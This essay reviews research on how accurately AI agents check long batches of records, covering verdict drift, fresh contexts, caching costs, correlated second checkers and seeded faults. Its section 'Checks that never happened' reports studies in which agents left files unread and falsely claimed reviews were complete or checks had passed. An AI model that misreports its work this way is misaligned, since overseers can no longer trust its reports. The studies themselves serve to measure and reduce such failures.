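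The index is good at detecting repetitive text. In tests of OPT-2.7B, a small model, the index's correlation with the amount of repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86. But repetitive text tends to have low entropy, so the index partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Entropy alone was nearly as good at picking out the most repetitive answers, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.98 for the full index. Attention has the largest weight in the formula, but its AUROC alone was 0.31, which is worse than guessing.

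Marwah and colleagues say that "fatigue" is an analogy, and the word seems to refer only to these three statistics. Attention weights add up to 1, so the prompt's share tends to shrink as the text grows, even if nothing has gone wrong. The index also rises sharply within the first five tokens, which is too early to fit the usual meaning of tiredness. The tests covered models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and outputs of at most 120 tokens, less than an agent may write about a single record. They didn't measure whether the models judged anything correctly.

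Human vigilance declines with time on the task and recovers after a rest. In these experiments, a model's accuracy depended on what its context contained. Gamage found that models broke more rules as the amount of text grew, but that the number of turns made no detectable difference after controlling for the amount of text. Serval's model recovered without a rest when it received the correct count. Clearing a checking agent's context might also help, and would take no time.

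### From doing to checking

Most studies of long runs measure how well agents carry out tasks rather than how accurately they judge items. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 trajectories of agents that used websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks by adding required steps. As the tasks grew, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main kinds of failure. An agent checking a fixed list of records has little to plan, so these results provide little evidence about how accurate its 150th verdict would be.

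The running-sum experiments imply that checking gets less accurate over a long run only if four things are true:

1. Models become less accurate at single steps as a run grows. The evidence for this is good for models that answer without reasoning.
2. The cause is also present when a model checks items. This is only partly true. A checking agent's context also fills with text and past answers, but a wrong verdict on record 40 doesn't change record 41 or the register. A wrong total, by contrast, is the starting point for the next one.
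3. Wrong verdicts make later verdicts less accurate, and don't merely change them. Xie and Alanwar altered many later verdicts by swapping the earlier ones, but their counts don't show whether the new verdicts were worse.
4. The effect occurs in models that reason before each verdict. The Qwen3 results suggest that it may not.

We therefore should not use the size of the decline in the running sum to estimate how much a checking agent's accuracy would fall. Evidence on how losses develop is limited even for conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies scored a single answer after at most a few turns, which can show that history harms performance but not whether the harm keeps growing.

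### Verdicts after 5 or 50 earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) is the most direct test of checking. Twelve models answered yes or no to whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models saw each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

Earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, toward the majority verdict. The shift was about twice as large for items a model had judged inconsistently when it saw them alone. Histories full of "no" had about 1.5 times as much effect as histories full of "yes". The shift was the same size after 50 earlier verdicts as after five, so on this evidence earlier verdicts would affect record 150 no more than record 10.

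A shift of this kind could still cause mistakes throughout a long batch. If 2% of supplier records are wrong, nearly all of the agent's earlier verdicts will be passes, even if all of them are correct. That history would make the agent more likely to pass the next record, which would raise misses and lower false alarms, as happens with people when errors are rare. Hida and colleagues found a different pattern when models screened studies in batches of 20, so the prediction needs a direct test.

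About 7% of the responses in Temkit's study were unreadable, and under the worst assumption about them the standardised effect would shrink from 0.17 to about 0.03. The paper defines positive scores as agreement with the history but reports agreement as negative, so the direction of the shift is known only from Temkit's description. The models could write at most 100 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) supports the general point, concluding that judges do not score independently when they can see earlier scores.

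### Checks that never happened

An agent can also miss a fault because it never opens the item. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or deciding whether a collection of 240 proofs was ready for approval. Each job had at least 100 files and one to four planted defects. All the files would have fitted in each proprietary model's context. The researchers checked the record of each run and counted a file as read if even one distinctive line from it had entered the context.

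Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 409 of those runs, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that the review was complete. In 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it disclosed that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of incomplete runs with a false claim or an omission (59%), and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest (96%).

Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read all the evidence. The published figures imply that agents read all the evidence for about 60% of the planted defects and reported 83% of those, but only 2% of the rest. Incomplete reading therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the misses. In Drury's terms, the agents mostly failed at searching rather than deciding.

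Some agents read a defect and still approved the work. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it for approval. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, without noting the change, and then found nothing wrong. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model may have reproduced a familiar argument instead of checking the proof it was given.

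These rates probably overstate the problem for a list of supplier records. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they asked for a one-page brief rather than a verdict on every file. An agent that must return 200 verdicts can't skip a record without leaving a gap or inventing a verdict.

In ordinary programming work, agents also report checks they didn't do. In a set of 32 reviews of coding agents in *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 described skipped or merged steps. At least 10 described failures to check the work as instructed, such as running narrower tests than requested or claiming that every check had passed when some had failed. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the record contradicted six reports on newly built software. In four of them, the agent said that the code worked or had passed a check, although the final version had never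 run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 110 false claims, about a third of those it analysed, as overstating how complete the work was.

Even when agents check their work, the check may provide little reassurance. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They started to check their finished work more than 99% of the time, and when they reported an error, it was real 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the study's score for the reliability of a passing result averaged only 52%.

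These figures describe whole runs, so they don't show whether agents skip more items towards the end. A company could find out for its own agent by comparing the verdicts with the log of register searches. If the agent searched for 49 of the first 50 suppliers but only 30 of the last 50, it would have given at least some of its late verdicts without checking.

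## Rest breaks, shorter sessions and fresh contexts

Rules limit how long people in airports and medical laboratories may inspect without a break. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who screen cabin baggage normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least 10. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite British guidance that requires breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening.

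A language model doesn't tire, so its closest equivalent to a break is a fresh context, a new call that carries over only the instructions. Breaks and fresh contexts work in different ways, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

### Breaks for people

The 20-minute limit seems to come from vigilance research rather than research on baggage, although Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, cite only an airport security expert for this. They tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. Airports insert pictures of fictional threats into X-rays of real bags, which lets them record how many of these threats each screener catches. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group caught 85.5% of the inserted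 threats and the second caught 85.7%.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The long sessions averaged only 35 minutes, and when screeners gave a reason for ending one early, it was usually external. Hit rates also varied a lot between the 41 screeners, so the result is compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

Breaks probably matter more when the work is fast. In the long sessions, hit rates fell only at high workload, which applied to about 15% of the images. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. In that study, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Their miss rate roughly doubled in half an hour, mostly after the 20-minute limit. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes, which is also when the screeners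 in their own study said it became difficult to continue.

Experiments on breaks have had mixed results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which breaks reduced the vigilance decrement, whether people chose them or not, and at least one in which breaks did not reduce it. Over an hour of simulated baggage screening, professionals detected threats about equally well with and without 10-minute breaks, although those who worked continuously reported more distress. Novices did equally well with 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wanted.

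Experts who read mammograms recalled more women for further tests after a break, and most of the extra recalls were false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases without interruption and choose their own breaks.

None of these benefits carries over to a model, because a pause leaves its context unchanged.

### What a fresh context removes

A fresh context removes the model's earlier verdicts and the text of the other items. This is more like bringing in an equally skilled colleague who hasn't seen any of the day's work than giving an inspector a rest.

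Starting a fresh context should help, because Sinha and colleagues found that both the length of a model's history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. Deleting the history should therefore help more than correcting it, as long as the next item doesn't depend on it. The gain may be small for models that reason before answering, since their own earlier errors did not affect the Qwen3 reasoning models.

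Smaller batches are a partial version of the same remedy. They maintain average accuracy fairly well, because most recent models can handle up to about 100 easy items in one prompt. But they do much less to keep individual verdicts from changing. Xie and Alanwar found that even batches of five changed many verdicts.

Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt. As an alternative, they describe blocking the connections between items inside the model, so that each verdict depends only on the shared instructions and its own item. Several items could then share a prompt without affecting one another. This requires control over how the model runs, so it mainly suits organisations that run their own models.

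Checking each item alone prevents the rest of a batch from affecting its verdict, but doesn't by itself make the verdict right. After adjusting for differences in threshold, Xie and Alanwar found that single-item verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict from 13 batches about as often as verdicts from one additional batch did (10.4% and 11.0% of the time). They conclude that judging an item alone is "no privileged context".

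### A million single steps

One striking demonstration of splitting up work uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

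*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate call for every move. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, contained only the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Fresh contexts alone could not have achieved this. Even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, the chance of a flawless run would be practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is only one plausible wrong answer, then

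chance that the accepted move is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and the required lead of three votes (k = 3), about one accepted move in a billion would be wrong, and the whole run would succeed about 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two votes, it would succeed about 35% of the time. The actual errors were not fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks, which is the best evidence that the fresh contexts themselves helped. Each call included about the same amount of text however long the task was, so longer tasks didn't add text that could cause errors. The researchers didn't test voting with a growing context, so the experiment doesn't show how much voting and fresh contexts each contributed.

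Checking supplier records is easier than the puzzle in one respect, because each record can be checked independently. In the puzzle, every call had to report the new arrangement correctly so that the next call could start from it. But the puzzle is easier in another respect, because each move has a clear right answer that the model nearly always finds. If a model usually misjudges a particular record even when checking it alone, neither a fresh context nor voting will help.

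Meyerson and colleagues also calculated that the cost of a reliable run rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because a vote counts only if the whole sequence matches another, and long sequences rarely match. At 99% accuracy per move, a run with 1,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as a run with one move per call. The calculation does not apply to independent verdicts on a list of records, since a program can count the votes for each record separately.

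### Splitting up long documents

Tests on long documents are closer to checking a batch. In the Oolong benchmark, a model must classify the entries in a long text and combine the results, for example to find the most common category. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a system that keeps the text outside the model's context. The model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh model call and combines the answers. They also wrote a harder version, Oolong-Pairs, in which the answer depends on pairs of entries.

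The table shows scores out of 100 with GPT-5 as the main model. The fresh calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Oolong | Oolong-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text in one context | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarise when the context fills up | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Write programs, without fresh calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Write programs that make fresh calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

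The third and fourth rows are the most useful to compare, because both systems could write programs but only one could send pieces to fresh calls. On Oolong, the fresh calls raised the score by 20 points even though a smaller model answered them. Without them, models tended to search for keywords instead. Each Oolong question cost an average of $0.43 with one level of fresh calls and $0.14 when the model read the whole text. There were only 50 Oolong questions and 20 about pairs, so the exact gains are uncertain.

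In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) gave the pieces to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts for part of a job, each with its own context and tools. On 199 Oolong questions, GPT-5 scored 59.2% when it read the whole document, 71.8% as an ordinary coding agent and 81.4% when it could start a sub-agent for each entry or group of entries. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sub-agent system scored 89.8%.

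The 22-point gain over reading the whole document overstates the benefit of fresh contexts, because the documents came in 13 lengths, from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and the four longest did not fit in GPT-5's context. The coding agent is a fairer comparison, but it mostly classified entries with simple text-matching rules. Part of the sub-agents' advantage over the coding agent may therefore come from actually reading each entry, rather than from reading it in isolation.

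When GPT-5 used sub-agents, its scores still fell with document length, from 93% or higher on documents of up to 16,000 tokens to between 53% and 80% on those of more than 500,000. The scores could have fallen even if the sub-agents were just as accurate per entry, because a longer document has more entries, and a count that is off by one loses a quarter of the marks. Hit rates and false-alarm rates per entry would show whether accuracy fell, but neither Lumer and Paul nor Zhang and colleagues report them.

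The agent in charge can also fail to split up the work. Lumer and Paul report that it sometimes answered directly instead of starting sub-agents, mostly with longer documents, although elsewhere they write that every run started sub-agents. For a fixed list of supplier records, an ordinary program can split the work instead, by looping through the list and making one model call per record. Every record then reaches the model, which would prevent many of the misses that Smyth and colleagues found when agents left files unread.

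A flat list of records needs only one level of splitting, and adding more levels doesn't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder scored 48 on Oolong with one level of fresh calls but 26 with two and 32 with three, partly because it made more programming errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and very high token use.

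### What summaries lose

Many agents summarise their context when it gets too long and then continue from the summary. This shortens the text and removes most of the old verdicts, but it is safe only if the agent no longer needs the details the summary leaves out.

The Oolong scores are weak evidence about summarising. The summarising agent did about as badly as GPT-5 did when it read everything, but both sets of texts would have fitted into GPT-5's context, so the agent may have summarised very little. A better test used questions about 1,000 documents, which together came to 6 to 11 million tokens. The summarising agent answered 70.5% of these questions correctly, while the system that sent pieces to fresh calls answered 91.3%. The summaries were therefore useful, but they probably lost details that some answers needed. They were written by a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, to save money, and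 a stronger model's summaries might have lost less.

A checker's summary could easily omit details needed for later checks. For example, "Records 1 to 100 checked, three faults found" leaves out the bank account numbers that would reveal a duplicate at record 150. A mistake in the summary may also persist, as the altered count did in Serval's experiment.

For independent records, it seems safer to save each verdict and its reasons in a file and then clear the context completely, so that nothing depends on which information the model keeps.

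### The cost of single calls

The usual objection to single-item calls is that each one repeats the instructions. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of 100 records takes 150. One call with all the records uses 2,000 + 15,000 = 17,000 input tokens, while 100 separate calls use 100 × 2,150 = 215,000, almost 13 times as many.

Caching removes most of the difference, because providers charge less for repeated text at the start of a prompt. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, you pay for the instructions in full on the first call and the equivalent of 200 tokens on each of the other 99. The total is 2,000 + 19,800 + 15,000 = 36,800. The table compares other batch sizes, in equivalents of full-price input tokens.

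| Records per call | Calls | Without caching | With caching at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| 25 | 4 | 23,000 | 17,600 |
| 10 | 10 | 35,000 | 18,800 |
| 1 | 100 | 215,000 | 36,800 |

With caching, judging records one at a time costs about as much as judging them in batches of ten without caching. The caching works only if the instructions come before the record.

These prices are realistic. Xie and Alanwar checked them in September 2026 and found that Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 on, charged a tenth of the normal price or less for cached text. However, the shared text must meet a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. On a model with the highest minimum, the 2,000-token instructions would not qualify, and single calls would cost the full 215,000. Adding worked examples to bring the instructions up to 4,096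 tokens would reduce the total to about 59,600. Organisations that run their own models can reuse shared text of any length with almost no extra computation, so for them single calls need little more input computation than one large batch.

The example leaves out the cost of the model's output, which may be higher than the cost of its input. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each record and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the output for 100 records costs as much as 250,000 input tokens. Batching would reduce this cost mainly by making the model reason less about each record, which could make its verdicts worse.

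### Pace and reasoning

Slowing down helps human inspectors up to a point, as it did the chip inspectors at IBM, but extra time helps only if people use it. The baggage screeners had 20 seconds per image but averaged less than four, and they sped up during a session. A longer limit would probably have changed nothing for most images.

Models usually judge more accurately when they reason more about each item. How many seconds they take is irrelevant, because running a model on a slower computer does not improve its verdicts.

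Single-item calls work partly because the model reasons more about each item. At the typical rate in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, ten separate calls would produce about three and a half times as much reasoning as one call with all ten tasks. Separate calls also let a company give every record the same reasoning budget, or give difficult records a larger one. In a batch, it can set only a total budget and has to rely on the model to divide it sensibly.

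Longer reasoning can be a sign of error, however. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues think the model had become confused and kept reasoning without making progress, so the length was probably a symptom rather than a cause. They discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens and asked again. When an agent checks supplier records, unusually long reasoning about one record might similarly be a reason to check that record again.

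### Faults that only comparison reveals

Some faults show up only when records are compared. Two suppliers may share a bank account, or one supplier may appear twice under slightly different names. Each record could match the official register, so a model that checks them one at a time would pass both.

Putting all the records into one prompt makes such faults visible, but the model may still miss them, as Serval's small model sometimes did when the original was far back in the text. GPT-5, a strong 2025 model, scored only 0.1 on Oolong-Pairs, where it had to consider nearly every pair.

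Making a separate call for each pair is possible but wasteful, since 200 records form 19,900 pairs. A method that needs fewer calls is to process each record in its own call, extracting the details that matter, such as the name, address and bank account, and then compare them with an ordinary program. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on Oolong-Pairs, where fresh calls interpreted the entries and a program combined the results.

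A program compares only the details that somebody thought to extract. It would miss a dozen new suppliers describing their business in oddly similar words unless someone had anticipated that pattern. Seeing neighbouring items can help a model here, as it did when Yang and colleagues had a model check sellers for fraud in small groups. A company could therefore judge each record against the register in its own call, then run a separate pass over groups of records to look only for suspicious combinations. The verdicts from the single calls would stay independent of the batch.

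## Second inspectors, seeded faults and feedback

Besides giving inspectors rest, factories, clinics and airports try to keep inspection reliable by adding a second inspector, planting known faults among the items, and telling inspectors how well they are doing.

### Two checkers who miss the same faults

Suppose two inspectors each miss 20% of faults, and the factory investigates every item that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 4% of the time. More generally, if each misses a share m of the faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

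joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 12%. With a correlation of 1, it is still 20%, so the second inspector catches no additional faults. This rule also raises the false alarm rate. If each inspector independently flags 2% of sound items, together they flag almost 4%.

The correlation between two calls to the same model depends on whether the model misses particular faults every time or only sometimes. If a model always misses 10% of the faults, misses another 20% half the time, and always catches the rest, its miss rate is 20%. A second call lowers that to 15% and a third to 12.5%, but more calls can't bring it below 10%. The correlation between two calls is about 0.69.

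Some models hardly vary when a request is repeated, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked four models 30 questions about legal documents, sending each request twelve times. Gemini 3.5 Flash always gave the same answer to the same question. Taking the majority of three identical calls changed the four models' accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Other judges are less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and raising that to 95% took a majority of about 11 runs.

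*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most relevant measurement, because the task was to find faults. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Either a fresh session of the same model or GPT-5.4 then reviewed them. In one round, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Together they found 57%, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews.

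These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses. The counts for three Claude reviews imply 0.54 for one pair and at least 0.36 for each of the other two. A different model therefore gave a more independent second opinion, though it was far from fully independent.

GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The figures for Claude are also uncertain, because its three reviews found very different numbers of errors (56, 37 and 29) and Song could not check those records against the model's raw output.

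Studies of LLM judges have measured how often models make the same mistakes on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The last column of the table shows what the joint miss rate would be if each checker missed 20% of faults.

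| Checkers | Correlation between errors | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, two fresh sessions (Song) | 0.36 or more; 0.54 for one pair | 10–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 0.31 | 9% |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56–0.60 | 13–14% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% |
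| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |

The strongest models shared the most errors. On one of the two datasets, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. But in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with one another (0.40).

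The correlation of 0.07 makes a weak second checker look better than it is. The small open models were wrong about a third of the time, so as second inspectors they would raise many false alarms. The large gap in accuracy between the small and leading models also limits the correlation. Even if a small model got wrong every item that a leading model got wrong, the correlation would only be about 0.5.

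Adding more judges soon stops helping. Under the usual formula, k judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for Kohli's nine. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers, since a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most.

Correlations are probably lower on some checking tasks. The overlap that Peng and colleagues found between leading judges of research reports corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 if each judge was wrong 8% of the time. Correlations may be higher for confident mistakes, such as those that cheap judges shared with Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern with another model, Decider. Three LLM judges repeated Decider's 84 confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

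How the two verdicts are combined also matters. AHRQ PSNet's *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms in which a second reader led to more detected cancers and fewer recalls. If any reader could recall a woman alone, a second reader could only add recalls. In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements and can overrule a false alarm. A company could similarly send a person only the records on which two models disagree, but this would not catch faults that both models miss.

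### When each checker relies on the other

A second checker may make the first one less careful. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, people who overheard someone apparently having a seizure were less likely to get help if they thought others could hear it too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The same may happen when inspectors know that a colleague will examine the same part, though an emergency is quite unlike an inspection.

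*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Claude models. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both.

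The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to notice or try to fix the harm it would cause. Averaged over the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task. The evidence depends on a language model's labels of the agents' behaviour, and the model had access to each run's outcome, which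 could have influenced its labels.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, added 26 percentage points to the share of sepsis cases caught. With a written safety specification as well, the gain was 32 points.

Building software is different from checking a list, so effects on record checking could be much smaller. But a company can easily guard against them by running its two checkers as separate calls and not mentioning either one to the other, so that neither model's context gives it a reason to leave work to the other.

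### Reading in the opposite order

If inspectors get worse during a batch, two inspectors who start at the same end will both be at their worst on the same items. Suppose each misses 10% of faults in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, and their errors are otherwise independent. If they work in the same order, 1% of faults in the first half and 9% in the second get past both inspectors, or 5% overall. If they work in opposite orders, 3% get past both in each half.

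*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the plan for a trial of this idea in English breast screening. The trial was designed to pick up an increase of one detected cancer per 2,000 women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 1,194,147 women, whose mammograms came in batches of typically about 35.

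| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Having the two readers check each batch in opposite orders made no detectable difference. The upper end of the confidence interval for cancers detected is about one extra case per 2,500 women, so the hoped-for gain is unlikely. The second reader could see the first reader's decision in 30 of the 46 centres, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where the software hid it.

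This is probably because readers' cancer detection held steady through each batch, so there was no decline for opposite reading orders to offset. Their recall rate did fall, so reading in opposite orders could have produced more disagreements. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that even when two readers use the same order, their extra recalls early in the batch may be for different women, because they notice different things.

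Order affects models differently, because shuffling a batch can change many verdicts even if accuracy doesn't fall from start to end. A second pass in a new order may catch some faults the first missed, but it may also raise new false alarms. Voting over several orders removes only some of this instability. Reversing the order makes most sense when a model gets worse towards the end of a batch, as Korikov and colleagues found with 90 passages in a prompt. If the model checks each record in a separate call, there is no order to reverse.

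### Seeded faults

The fictional threats that airports insert into X-rays also provide feedback, because the system tells screeners that a threat was fictional as soon as they detect it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how much the system helps.

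*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports two laboratory experiments that compared seeded faults with a second reader. In one condition, two volunteers searched each image. In the other, one volunteer searched each image, and the effort this saved went to searching extra images that always contained a target. These extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and volunteers received feedback on them. In both conditions, a further volunteer reviewed doubtful cases.

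In the second experiment, which used blurred discs that resembled tumours, hits and false alarms were both higher with the seeded images but d′ was about the same, so the seeds seem mainly to have loosened the threshold. With only 14 main volunteers in each experiment, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The workload also wasn't quite equal. In the first experiment, volunteers took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when there were seeded images, and 13.5 seconds when there weren't.

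The 2026 probe-trial experiments had better results. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes, and some blocks had 50 seeded targets spread through the task. In two of the experiments, seeding raised the hit rate on the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms did not change significantly.

But seeding helped only with targets that resembled the seeds. When students looked for two different letters and all the seeds were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that students did not search more of the display but looked first at shapes that resembled the common seeds, which may explain the result. The benefit appeared even without feedback on the seeded targets, so it probably came mostly from making those targets seem more common.

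Seeded faults can measure any checker's miss rate, including a model's, because the company knows the right answers. Using them to keep a model alert needs separate justification, because it could work only if one record affects how the model checks the next.

The number of seeds needed to measure a miss rate m to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / e²

Estimating a miss rate of 10% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 140 seeded faults, and a margin of 2 points takes about 860. Comparing parts of a batch also takes many seeded faults. With 70 in each half, the difference between the two miss rates would still be uncertain by about 10 points either way.

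Adding all 140 seeds to one batch of 200 supplier records would raise the share of faulty records from 2% to 42%, so it would be better to add five to each of 28 batches. The company would need more seeds if misses cluster, for example because the model sometimes loses its place and misjudges a whole run of records. The mammography trial allowed for clustering by multiplying its sample size by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of cases per batch and r is the correlation within a batch. With five seeds per batch and a correlation of 0.1, the company would need 196 seeds instead of 140.

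The miss rate for seeded faults is useful only if they resemble real ones. A registration number with one wrong digit may be much easier to catch than a change in a supplier's legal owner. Past errors from the company's records would make good seeds. When records share a prompt, a seed can also change the verdicts on neighbouring records, so the measurement is cleaner with one record per call.

Separate calls also rule out any effect on alertness, because the model never sees the seeds in other calls. In one long session, the seeds that the model flags would interrupt a long run of passes. Temkit's finding that verdicts drift towards the majority of earlier ones suggests that these flags could make the model slightly more likely to flag the next record. That would be a shift in threshold, which simpler methods can also produce.

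### Feedback, rewards and the threshold

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search for rare targets with short blocks in which targets were common. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. At intervals, they also searched ten blocks of 40 images in which half had targets, and received feedback on those. They missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so d′ stayed about the same.

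In two later studies, of baggage screeners and of experts who examine cervical cells, bursts also improved d′. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so people need frequent bursts. In the 2007 experiment, the bursts increased the number of images by 40%.

Rewards can also change the threshold by making a miss matter more to the inspector. Take an inspector with a d′ of 2.93 who checks 1,000 items, ten of them faulty. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold is the one that produces the fewest mistakes, about five misses and one false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best threshold produces two or three misses and about 12 false alarms, although the inspector is no better at recognising faults. Rewards may also increase effort, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that the improvement in vigilance tasks is brief.

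A company can adjust a model's threshold without offering it a reward. It can ask the model to score each record from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be wrong, then choose the score above which a person investigates. Testing the model on seeded faults and a sample of records known to be sound shows how many misses and false alarms each cut-off would produce. This is probably more reliable than stating the fault rate in the prompt, since telling models the true share of relevant studies barely changed their verdicts in tests by Hida and colleagues. It works only if the scores distinguish faulty records from sound ones, and if a model gives nearly every record a 5, there are few useful cut-offs to choose from.

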